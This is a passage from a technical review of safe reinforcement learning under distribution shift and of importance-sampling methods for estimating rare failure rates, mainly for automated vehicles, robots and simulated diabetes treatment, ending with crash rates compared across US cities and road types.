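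The penalty weight $\lambda(s)$ that the method learns for each state also shows how the limit affects the policy there. In theory, the weight settles at zero where the policy is well within the limit and at a positive value where the limit constrains it. In practice, Ma and colleagues treat any weight above 2 as a sign that no policy can meet the limit. In one episode, the weight rose above 2 while the robot's way was obstructed by moving blocks, and the robot turned away and waited. The weight fell once the blocks had moved and reached zero when the robot had a clear path to its goal.

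A continuous task has infinitely many starts, so the algorithm cannot add up a separate constraint for each. It works with an average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[-V(s)+\lambda(s)\,(V_C(s)-d)\big]$$

where $V(s)$ and $V_C(s)$ are the expected reward and cost from state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to lower this quantity and the weights to raise it. Ma and colleagues prove that an optimal solution also solves the original per-start problem, because multiplying a constraint by a positive probability doesn't change whether it holds. But a start that never occurs in training has a probability of zero and therefore no constraint. A very rare start has a constraint in theory but contributes few updates, so the networks mostly have to extrapolate from commoner ones.

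The per-start method exceeded the limit in far fewer test episodes than the standard methods, the worst of which exceeded it in 77 of 100. Ma and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. They did not change the mix of episodes for the test, so the results show how unevenly an average constraint spreads the safety cost, but not the effect of a shift in that mix.

### Training for changed dynamics

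Queeney and colleagues did change the conditions between training and testing. They trained simulated robots on five tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart and making a four-legged robot run. Each episode had 1,000 steps, and the safety budget allowed 100 unsafe ones, such as those in which the cart left its permitted range or a joint moved too fast. They trained each policy in one nominal setting with five seeds, then ran ten episodes in each altered setting. Relative to nominal values, they varied the pole's length from 0.75 to 1.25 times, a two-legged robot's torso length from one third to five thirds, and the four-legged robot's density from 0.5 to 1.5 times.

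The table gives the share of test cases (one policy in one setting) within the budget, and the average cost and reward relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Within budget | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Adversary, intervening 10% of the time | 88% | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Adversary, intervening 5% of the time | 82% | 0.48 | 1.05 |
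| Risk-averse model uncertainty | 80% | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Domain randomisation, property varied in the test | 76% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Domain randomisation, another property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Queeney and colleagues proposed optimal transport perturbations. After the robot takes a step, a small neural network alters the recorded movement by about 2 per cent on average, in the direction that raises the predicted cost. A second network alters it to lower the predicted reward. The algorithm learns its estimates from these altered records, so the policy becomes more careful without the robot experiencing the disturbances. An adversary that interferes with the robot's actions gives similar protection but causes extra unsafe steps during training.

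The new method cut the average cost by about two thirds and raised the average reward over the test settings by 6 per cent. In most cases, however, the reward fell in the nominal setting, so a robot that never encountered a change would usually have done better with standard training.

A property such as pole length stays fixed throughout an episode, so each test setting can serve as a stratum. An engineer who knew how common each setting was in use could then reweight the results. Queeney and colleagues chose the settings to cover a range and gave no frequencies. Their 87 per cent is therefore a share of test cases, not the probability that a robot in service will meet its budget.

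Domain randomisation, which trains the policy on many versions of the simulator, is the usual method for moving a policy from simulation to a real machine. In the table, it did well on reward but helped safety much less if the engineers varied the wrong property. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The researchers trained each policy in simulation with five seeds, then ran five trials on the car and ten on the robot. With domain randomisation, the policies met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines.

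Domain randomisation constrains the average cost over all the simulators, so a policy can exceed the budget in some of them. The real machine may also lie outside the range the simulators cover. In a simulated version of the car task, As and colleagues widened the training range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still exceeded its budget in the test. The test simulator included tyre forces and motor behaviour that the training simulator left out, and probably no throttle setting could reproduce them.

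Their own method adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators disagree:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$$

where $v(s,a)$ is the variance of the next state across several randomised simulators, and $\lambda$ here sets the size of the penalty. The policy then avoids situations in which small differences in the dynamics have large effects, such as a pole balanced almost upright. Policies trained this way met the budget on both machines. On the Go1 their reward dropped by about as much between simulation and reality as it did with domain randomisation, and on the car they earned more, because the faster policies tended to overshoot the target. The robot completed every trial without falling. With risk-averse model uncertainty, which had done fairly well in the simulations by Queeney and colleagues, it completed only 12 per cent of them, although As and colleagues had left that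 method at its default settings.

The safety guarantee assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the mismatch between simulator and reality, which nobody can check in advance. As et al. suggest starting with a large $\lambda$ on the real machine and reducing it until the measured cost is close to the budget. This recovers reward but uses up the margin that would have protected the policy if conditions changed later.

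Vignola and colleagues found a similar weakness in averages while a policy was still learning. Their algorithm learns several possible models of how the system moves and requires the policy to stay within the budget in all of them. When they applied the budget only to the average of the models, the policy exceeded it on both simulated balancing tasks, with five seeds each. On a real race car, with three seeds, a similar simplification led to higher costs, measured as the energy lost in collisions with an obstacle.

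### From one patient to others

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight standard algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes. The policy recommends insulin doses and meals, and the simulator calculates their effect on the patient's blood glucose. To meet the safety targets, a policy had to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre for more than 80 per cent of the time, and keep a risk index that penalises dangerously low and high readings below 5. For each combination of age group and type of diabetes and treatment, they trained the algorithms on one patient, then tested the policies on nine others without further training.

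On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met both targets, keeping glucose in range 83 to 89 per cent of the time with an average risk index between 3.3 and 4.8. On the new patients, none of the seven met either target. Their time in range fell to 74 to 78 per cent, and their risk index rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth algorithm had learned little and did about equally badly on both groups, keeping glucose in range 37 per cent of the time on the training patients and 39 per cent on the new ones.

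Repeating the training with other seeds would not have revealed the problem, because the variation between runs does not measure how performance changes on new patients. For one algorithm, the time in range varied by only about 0.4 percentage points between runs in each group, but it was 12.7 points lower for the new patients than for the training patients.

The same figures show how much the mix of patients matters. With constrained policy optimisation, one of the better algorithms, the average risk index was 4.09 for the training patients and 5.72 for the new ones. A clinic would meet the target of 5 on average only if at least 44 per cent of its patients responded like the training patients. With the weakest of the seven algorithms, at least 89 per cent would have to.

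Training on one patient is an extreme case, which Kwon and colleagues chose because data on individual patients are scarce. A developer with records from fifty patients would probably see a smaller drop. The episodes also lasted one day in training and seven in evaluation, which may explain part of the drop.

### Adapting to new conditions

A developer can let the system adapt to new conditions instead of making one policy robust to all of them. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) did this with a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the probability of a future violation. If the estimate is too high, a separate recovery policy takes control. They first trained the critic on recorded data from several versions of a task, using a method that lets it adapt quickly to another version. They then updated it with a small set of data from the new version before letting the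 robot learn the task in that version.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks, with five seeds each. In one, the training poles had lengths from 0.4 to 0.8 and the test pole had a length of 1. In two others, a running robot had lost power in one of its joints. The method reduced violations by up to half compared with earlier algorithms and performed the tasks about as well as the best of them. The benefit was largest for the damaged robots and small in two navigation tasks, probably because the safe routes in those tasks hardly changed with the dynamics.

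These results are counts of violations during learning, not the cost per episode of a finished policy. They also leave out the violations that occur while collecting data to adapt the critic. For one damaged robot, the small data set contained 40,000 steps of a random policy on that robot, including about 2,400 violations. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of the data worked nearly as well, which would still mean about 600 violations if they were evenly spread. That is acceptable in a simulator, but few people would run a random policy on a damaged robot near other people.

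Later methods leave the trained policy unchanged and adjust its behaviour in use. Kwon and colleagues added a shield to their diabetes policies. It predicts the patient's glucose after each of the policy's preferred doses and meals, and discourages those predicted to take glucose too low or too high. The predictor adapts to each patient by combining several learned patterns of glucose response in proportions that fit the patient's recent readings. If glucose falls below 60, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates regardless of the prediction.

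Kwon and colleagues report average results for eight algorithms in three patient groups: type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one. Two of the 24 averages met both safety targets without the shield, and 14 met them with it. The gains were largest for type 2 patients with a pump, whose time in range rose by about 14 percentage points under two of the algorithms. For type 2 patients without a pump, the shield made glucose levels less stable under three algorithms. The shield can do little for a policy that rarely proposes a good dose, and an unannounced meal or sudden stress can make the shield's predictions wrong.

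*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced agents that adapt to a new task from recent experience, without changing their parameters, and try to keep their cost within a budget set by the user. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check on each action, and cites the failures on unseen patients as a reason for it. The check compares a cautious estimate of the remaining cost with the remaining budget. Because this limit applies to the current episode, it does not depend on how common such episodes are. But the estimate depends on the training data and could be too low in conditions the agent has never encountered.

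### How training changes the mix

Training methods often change the episode distribution on purpose. A curriculum, for example, chooses episodes according to what the policy has yet to learn, usually by repeating those it does badly on. The average cost recorded during training is then an average over the curriculum's mix. If a curriculum made night rain a third of the delivery van's training trips and left the other trips in their test proportions, the van could fail on at most about 1.1 per cent of its night-rain trips within the budget of 0.005, compared with 32 per cent under the test mix. Enforcing the budget on the curriculum's average would therefore make the van much more cautious than enforcing it on the test mix. If the curriculum later dropped night rain because the van had mastered it, the same budget would become much looser.

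Oversampling hard episodes can teach the wrong action. Suppose the van has to choose a lane before a bend, and beyond the bend a broken-down car blocks the left lane in 90 per cent of episodes and the right lane in the other 10 per cent. The best policy is to take the right lane, which leads to a collision only in the 10 per cent of episodes where that lane is blocked. Once the van has learned this policy, a curriculum that repeats failures might raise the share of those episodes to 60 per cent. The left lane then becomes the better choice in training, with collisions in 40 per cent of episodes, but on the road it would lead to collisions in 90 per cent.

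The problem arises because the van cannot see the blockage in time. If it could, it would learn a separate response to each case, and the proportions would matter much less. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), by Jiang and colleagues, calls this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. The aleatoric uncertainty in the title is uncertainty about chance events that the policy cannot resolve before it acts.

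Their correction, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum keep choosing instructive episodes but restores the true frequencies of whatever is hidden. When the van reaches the bend, the simulator randomly picks again which lane is blocked, using the real probabilities given what the van has seen so far. The van then learns from the outcome of this fictitious step. It would again learn from nine left-lane blockages for every right-lane one, however often the curriculum brought it to the bend.

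In experiments with hidden chance events, policies trained with SAMPLR outperformed those trained on curricula without its correction. SAMPLR aims to maximize reward under the true distribution rather than to meet a cost budget, but the same problem arises when a cost budget is averaged over the wrong frequencies. The method requires engineers to know the true frequencies and to have a simulator that can restart from any chosen configuration. If they get the frequencies wrong, the correction will train the policy for the wrong distribution.

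In offline learning, developers can change the mix of episodes by selecting or reshaping the recorded ones. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes OASIS, a 2024 method that uses a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, to shift the data towards low-cost, high-reward episodes. Simpler methods discard costly episodes or give them less weight, which can leave too little variety in the data and make the policy overcautious.

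Selecting episodes by safety cost can also favour easy conditions instead of safe behaviour. If each of the van's recorded trips had a graded risk score, keeping the half with the lowest scores might remove every trip in night rain, including the best-driven ones. The policy would then learn from trips that look safe but include no night rain. Comparing episodes only with others that began in similar conditions would reduce this bias.

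*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also gives a bound that shows why coverage matters. The method trains a model to choose actions that lead to a requested reward and cost. For episodes of length $H$, the gap between what the user requests and what the policy delivers has a limit that grows in proportion to

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest share, over all starts, of recorded episodes that achieved the requested combination. If half the episodes from every start achieved it, the first factor is 4. If only one in a hundred did from some start, the factor is 102 and the limit is about 25 times looser. A request for low cost is therefore least reliable in conditions where the recorded policy seldom managed it.

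### What the papers report

Kwon and colleagues write that researchers typically evaluate safe reinforcement learning under the conditions used in training. Researchers who do change the conditions generally report what they changed.

| Work | Training conditions | Evaluation conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Obstacle tasks | The same tasks |
| Luo and colleagues | Poles of length 0.4 to 0.8 | A pole of length 1 |
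| Queeney and colleagues | A pole of length 1 | Poles of length 0.75 to 1.25 |
| As and colleagues | Simplified car simulators | A fuller simulator and a real car |
| Kwon and colleagues | One patient per group, for one day | Nine other patients, for seven days |

In their evaluation, Queeney and colleagues varied the pole's length by equal amounts in both directions. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how common each length is in use. The size of the result also depends on the range. If the lengths had run only from 0.95 to 1.05, standard training would probably have looked much safer.

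"Generalisation" can also refer to a change in cost limits. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests one policy with several limits. *CORMA* (2026) trains with some combinations of limits and tests with others, which it grades as slight, moderate or severe shifts by their distance from the training combinations. Some tests tighten one limit while relaxing another. This kind of generalisation is useful to an operator whose requirements differ between sites, but a policy that can respond to a new limit may still fail with new patients or on new roads. It would be valuable to grade changes in the mix of episodes in the same way, for instance by total variation distance.

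### Small tasks and rare failures

Simulated tasks work well for showing that a shift can make a policy exceed its safety budget, because the experimenter can change one property and hold everything else fixed. They also allow a fair comparison of training methods and can supply the per-stratum costs needed for reweighting. Standard policies have become unsafe under moderate changes in simulations of walking robots, race cars and diabetes treatment, with several different algorithms.

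The size of the effect is much harder to carry over. The budgets set by Ma, Queeney and their colleagues allowed unsafe behaviour in about a tenth of all steps, whereas the protection system at Sizewell B had to work in 999 of every 1,000 demands. A policy that is often slightly unsafe may respond to a shift differently from one that fails once in a thousand episodes, because rare failures tend to depend on unusual combinations of conditions, which a simple simulator may not contain. The five tasks used by Queeney and colleagues, for example, had deterministic dynamics and no other people or vehicles.

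There are also too few test episodes to detect rare failures reliably. A policy that fails in 26 per cent of episodes would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing ten without a failure. Even 50 trials on a real robot without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the policy fails in fewer than about 6 per cent of episodes like those tested.

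## Simulations that oversample dangerous situations

A simulator can run millions of episodes without hurting anyone, but serious failures may still be too rare to count. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) gives the American figures for 2013 as one police-reported crash for every 530,000 miles and one fatal crash for every 99 million. Estimating a failure rate to within 20 per cent, at 80 per cent confidence, requires about 41 failures. For a car with the average driver's fatal crash rate, that means about 4 billion miles, nearly all of them uneventful.

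Evaluators therefore oversample dangerous situations in the simulation and correct the failure count with importance weights. The delivery van's test results were corrected the same way, but here the evaluator chooses the test mix. If a situation is 1,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The weight is $f(x)/g(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the natural probability of situation $x$ and $g(x)$ is its probability in the simulation.

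The ideal $g$ would contain only situations that end in failure, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so one run would give it exactly. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing the failure rate, so the methods differ mainly in how they approximate the distribution.

### Riskier lane changes

Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when another car cuts in front of an automated one. Their data came from 98 cars in a trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, equipped to measure the distance to vehicles ahead. They found 403,581 lane changes and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing. They described each by the speed of the car cutting in, its distance ahead, and the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. They fitted standard probability curves to the reciprocals of the distance and the time to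 collision, so the dangerous cut-ins fall in the thin tail of large values.

The skewed distribution uses exponential curves with adjustable means. To choose the means, Zhao and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which works by repeated trial. It simulates a batch of cut-ins, keeps those that ended in a crash, and takes the weighted average of their values as the mean for the next batch:

$$m_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,C_k\,x_k}{\sum_k w_k\,C_k}$$

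where $C_k$ is 1 if run $k$ ends in a crash and 0 if not, $x_k$ is the reciprocal of the time to collision (or of the distance) in that run, and $w_k$ is its weight. Each batch had 500 cut-ins when the target was crashes. For conflicts, in which the automated car merely came too close, each batch had 100.

The automated car was a simple computer model with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking based on a 2011 Volvo. For conflicts, the search made short distances more common and left the times to collision almost unchanged. For crashes, it did the reverse, because the emergency brake responds to the time to collision. The table shows the driving distances needed to estimate each rate to within 20 per cent at 80 per cent confidence.

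| Event | Natural driving (miles) | Accelerated simulation (miles) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

These ratios are the source of the widely quoted acceleration of 2,000 to 20,000 times. Much of it comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes. For conflicts, the skewed distribution reduced the number of simulated cut-ins from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from simulating only the few seconds of each cut-in, whereas natural driving includes 7.64 miles for every closing cut-in. The 364 runs exclude the search, which took at least 1,000 more. The skewing helps more with crashes, which are much rarer than conflicts.

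In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the cross-entropy method to language models. They took school mathematics problems, turned the names and numbers into variables, and searched for values that made a model fail. Failures were highly concentrated. On one problem about juggling balls, 82 per cent of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. It also distinguished between two models with failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 per cent on the same problem.

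The search can only adjust its distribution using failures it has already sampled. If a batch contains none, Kim and colleagues leave the distribution unchanged. They also excluded combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study. The "five nines" of the title means a failure rate of 0.001 per cent, but most of the rates they measured precisely were ten to a hundred times higher. Their natural distribution also gives every combination of names and numbers the same probability, so the results don't measure how often models fail on the questions people ask.

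### Libraries of scenarios

A distribution tuned to one car's crashes may suit another car badly, and tuning it takes many tests of that car. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, proposed building a library of scenarios once and using it for many cars. They rank each scenario by its criticality,

$$V(x)=P(S\mid x)\,P(x)$$

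where $P(x)$ is the exposure frequency, or how often the scenario occurs on the road, and $P(S\mid x)$ is the "maneuver challenge", the probability that a stand-in car crashes in it. The stand-in is a driving model fitted to human behaviour, on the assumption that well-developed cars find broadly the same situations difficult.

Suppose one kind of cut-in occurs once in 1,000 encounters and causes a crash one time in 10,000, while another occurs once in a billion encounters and always causes a crash. Multiplying frequency by crash probability gives criticalities of $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, so the first kind gets 100 times as many tests. Feng and colleagues give the example of a meteor hitting the car, which is extremely dangerous but useless for comparing cars.

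Most scenarios have a criticality of practically zero, which gives no indication of where to search next. Feng and colleagues therefore guide the search with a substitute score based on both how close the cars come to colliding and how far the scenario is from common driving. They start the search from many points, and whenever it reaches a critical scenario, they examine neighbouring ones until criticality drops below a threshold. The scenarios above the threshold form the library.

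The tester draws most scenarios from the library, in proportion to their criticality, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ picks one from outside it. Without those extra scenarios, the weighted estimate is correct on average only if the tested car never crashes outside the library. Feng and colleagues also prove that the estimate would have no sampling error if the tested car's crash probability were a fixed multiple of the stand-in's in every scenario. The more the two cars differ in which scenarios are difficult for them, the more tests the method needs.

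### Failure predictors learned from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting state. After 300,000 episodes of training, one of their agents, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, failed only once in about 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough of its failures to train a predictor would have taken far too long, so they used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. The predictor can get the overall failure rate wrong as long as it ranks the starting states correctly.

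To find a failure, the method draws many starting states, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, it draws each starting state with a probability proportional to

$$P(x)\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the predicted probability of failure, and weights the results. The square root appears because one run gives only a pass or a fail. A start that is 100 times as risky gets 10 times the extra sampling, compared with 100 times in a scenario library.

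Uesato and colleagues tested the method on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car. The table gives the number of episodes needed to find one failure (the median of five agents) and to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent probability.

| Agent | Find a failure: random starts | Find a failure: predictor | Estimate the rate: random starts | Estimate the rate: predictor |
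|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor made finding a failure about 3,100 times more efficient but estimating the failure rate only 34 times more efficient. The gain was smaller for the rate because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure, while a search needs to find only one failure. The predictor also helped to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid. Random testing could not rank the 36 versions that never failed in its tests. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

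The method assumes that the final agent fails in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. Replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training was often efficient too. But for one humanoid agent, this found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those starting conditions while still failing from others.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a similar predictor to choose training scenarios for robots. They train a specialist policy on the risky scenarios, with weights that roughly restore the original frequencies. In most tasks, the robot switches to this policy when the predicted risk is high. This cut failure rates by 59 to 67 per cent in walking and object-handling tasks, and by 8 to 25 per cent on benchmarks for robots that follow verbal instructions.

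### Whole drives in adversarial traffic

A cut-in has three variables, but a drive through traffic has thousands, since every nearby driver makes a new choice at each moment. If the simulation changed all those choices, the weights would vary enormously, as they do in any long episode with altered dynamics. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by changing very few of the choices. At dangerous moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a hostile manoeuvre. All other cars behave naturally, so they have no effect on the weight.

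Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to train such a network because very few moments in traffic affect whether there is a crash. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the harmless moments from the training data and joins the rest. In a preliminary task, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The network then learned the task, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

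In the main simulation, an automated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.32 per cent of drives in hostile traffic and 0.000016 per cent in natural traffic, a ratio of about 20,000. After weighting, the two crash rates matched within the precision of the test. Reaching the chosen precision took 190 million drives in natural traffic and 91,000 in hostile traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction in drives was only about a tenth of the increase in crashes because the weights are unequal. By these figures, about 290 weighted crashes gave the same precision as 30 natural ones.

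The researchers also drove a real car on two empty test tracks while feeding its software simulated traffic. They estimated the crash rate to the required precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. With natural traffic, this would have taken more than 20 million drives on each track.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed an independent safety test, one half of which is this kind of weighted simulation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports the results of applying it to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Over about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test track, they estimated 0.00301 crashes per mile, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At one crash every 330 miles, 10,000 miles of natural traffic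 would contain about 30 crashes, so accelerated testing was hardly necessary to estimate the rate. The simulation did help find faults, including one in a small roundabout, where the car sometimes got stuck after replanning its path around another vehicle. The developers fixed the problem after hearing about it.

### When the simulation misses a kind of failure

Suppose an automated car has two weaknesses. On one trip in 100,000 it hits a car that cuts in, and on another one in 100,000 it hits a cyclist who emerges from behind a parked van, so its true failure rate is 0.00002 per trip. The evaluators know only about the cut-ins. Their skewed simulation produces a cut-in failure on 10 per cent of trips, each with a weight of 0.0001. It has fewer cyclists than real streets, so a cyclist failure occurs on one trip in a million, with a weight of 10.

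In 10,000 simulated trips, the evaluators see about 1,000 cut-in failures, which contribute 0.00001 to the estimate. There is a 99 per cent chance that they see no cyclist failure, in which case the estimate is half the true rate and its calculated standard error is only 3 per cent. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, one cyclist failure adds 10/10,000 = 0.001, and the estimate is about 50 times the true rate. The method is correct on average, but almost every evaluation gives a figure that is too low and looks precise.

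*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which concerns language models, calls this problem "under-coverage". It also occurred in the experiments on dense reinforcement learning. When the network learned from traffic it was controlling, crashes became increasingly frequent during training, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy instead.

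A common safeguard is to mix in natural episodes. If half the trips come from natural traffic, every situation is at least half as common in the simulation as on the road, so no weight can exceed 2. A cyclist failure then has a weight of about 1.8, and seeing one would make the estimate about 10 times too high instead of 50. However, the simulation produces only about half as many cut-in failures. Kim and colleagues use this safeguard. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest running ordinary random testing alongside the predictor and using the random-testing estimate if that testing finds several failures. In the worst case, this takes twice as much testing as random testing alone.

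Mixing natural trips with skewed ones limits how much a missed weakness can distort the estimate, but seldom reveals the weakness. In the example, the chance of seeing a cyclist failure in 10,000 trips rises only from 1 to about 5 per cent. If none of the 5,000 natural trips fails, they give a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 0.0006, 30 times the true rate. Claiming a lower bound requires assuming that the skewed half covers every important kind of failure.

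The extra episodes also need to follow natural frequencies. The scenario-library method is equally likely to pick any scenario outside the library. If there are a million of these and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, each has a probability of one in 10 million. A scenario that makes up 1 per cent of real traffic would then have a weight of 100,000 if it caused a crash. He and colleagues also warn that weights can be large even when every scenario has some chance of being picked.

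Evaluators can also give the skewed distribution several centres, one for each kind of failure. A distribution with only one centre may end up between two kinds of failure, and many samples are then wasted on harmless situations, as *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) illustrates. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) uses distributions with several centres to test, among other things, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Using several centres works well for failures that somebody has already found.

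### Finding failures and measuring their rate

Some simulations are designed only to find failures. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, took speeds, distances and braking rates from reconstructed crashes in China and combined them into 60,480 rear-end scenarios. A search algorithm looked for those in which Baidu's Apollo driving system crashed or came close to it. It found 84 per cent of the dangerous scenarios and 97 per cent of those that ended in a crash. These percentages measure how thorough the search was, not how often Apollo would crash, because the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur in real traffic.

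A search can still be more useful to an engineer than a failure rate, because it finds a specific failure to fix. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two search methods that found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random simulation had found none. It then analyzes the failures for shared patterns of sensor noise.

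The safety test by Liu and colleagues includes both kinds of evidence. Before the weighted simulation, the car has to pass a competency test of 14 skills, such as merging into a roundabout, without a collision. Autoware passed six. It failed the test with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, colliding in 79 per cent of runs, and the unprotected left turn, colliding in 2.6 per cent. Neither figure is a crash rate for the road, because the test deliberately oversamples high-risk cases and leaves out trivial ones. If drivers make thousands of unprotected left turns for every pedestrian who steps out, the left turns could cause more crashes than the pedestrian crossings.

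Evaluators can use a search for failures as the first stage of a rate estimate if the failures it finds show which scenarios the skewed distribution should sample more often. They then need new runs from that distribution, with a known probability for every scenario, because the fraction of the search's own runs that failed would mainly measure how good the search was.

### The model of natural driving

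The natural probability $f(x)$ in each weight comes from a model of how people drive. If the model makes hard cut-ins a third as common as they really are, their weights are a third of the correct size, and so is their contribution to the failure rate. Running more simulations reduces sampling error but doesn't correct this bias. Comparing the accelerated simulation with an unaccelerated one, as Zhao and Feng and their colleagues did, checks the weighting but not the driving model, because both simulations use that model.

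The model is hardest to check in the rare situations that matter most. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, their automated car would crash about once in 150,000 closing cut-ins. Their data contained about 174,000 of these, so the estimate depends on events so extreme that the whole data set might include only one. The probability of such events comes largely from the shape of the fitted curve. They found that an exponential and a Pareto curve both fitted the reciprocal of the time to collision well, and chose the exponential for simplicity.

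That choice could matter a great deal, because a Pareto curve has a heavier tail. For example, an exponential curve gives values more than 12 times the mean a probability of about 6 in a million. A Pareto curve with the same mean and a fairly mild tail (a shape parameter of 0.1) gives them about 200 in a million, 34 times as much. The two curves look similar over the range that contains most of the data.

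In Liu and colleagues' model, each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They tuned the chances of different human errors until the simulated crash types resembled the real ones. The simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The tuning accounts for part of this agreement. The comparison also concerns people driving among other people, who may behave differently around an automated car. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations of dangerous situations are biased in how they represent human behavior, vehicle motion and the frequency of different crashes. It uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated traffic.

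These simulations omit some kinds of failure. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects, so their crash rate excludes any crash caused by a camera or laser scanner missing an object. Their tests also covered only dry daytime driving at up to 30 miles per hour. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the road layout but not the weather.

An evaluator can reweight the same runs for another driving model, or for two cities with different driving habits, provided the simulation covered the situations that are common under the new model. If two models fit the data equally well but give failure rates that differ by a factor of 30, the evaluator needs more data on dangerous driving, because further simulation cannot show which model is right.

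## Crash rates adjusted for where and when vehicles drive

Real crash records remove the need for a model of how people drive, but they still come from a particular mix of roads and times of day. Road-safety researchers usually count crashes per mile instead of per trip. The calculation across strata is the same, except that each stratum is weighted by its share of mileage instead of its share of episodes.

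### How widely human crash rates vary

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), which covers the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States, reports that drivers on surface streets (all roads except freeways) are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile in Memphis as in Boston. The national average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. If a fleet crashed as often as local drivers, moving it from Boston to Memphis would raise its fatal crash rate more than eightfold with no change to its software.

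Across the 50 areas, the fatal crash rate is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) found that in five areas where self-driving cars operate, surface streets had 1.7 to 2.8 times the freeway rate for injury crashes and 1.2 to 5.3 times for fatal ones. Comparing a fleet with the human average for all roads therefore makes it look safer than it is if it drives on freeways, and less safe if it drives on surface streets. Freeway rates also vary by area, with about 2.4 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and about 0.7 in Phoenix.

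Some of the difference in crash rates between cities comes from record-keeping. Scanlon and colleagues cite a San Francisco study in which police reports missed 39 per cent of the severely injured vehicle occupants in hospital records. States also set different damage thresholds for reporting a crash. These differences affect counts of deaths and airbag deployments less, but Atlanta's freeway rates were still 2.8 times as high as Phoenix's for deaths and 2.9 times as high for airbag deployments.

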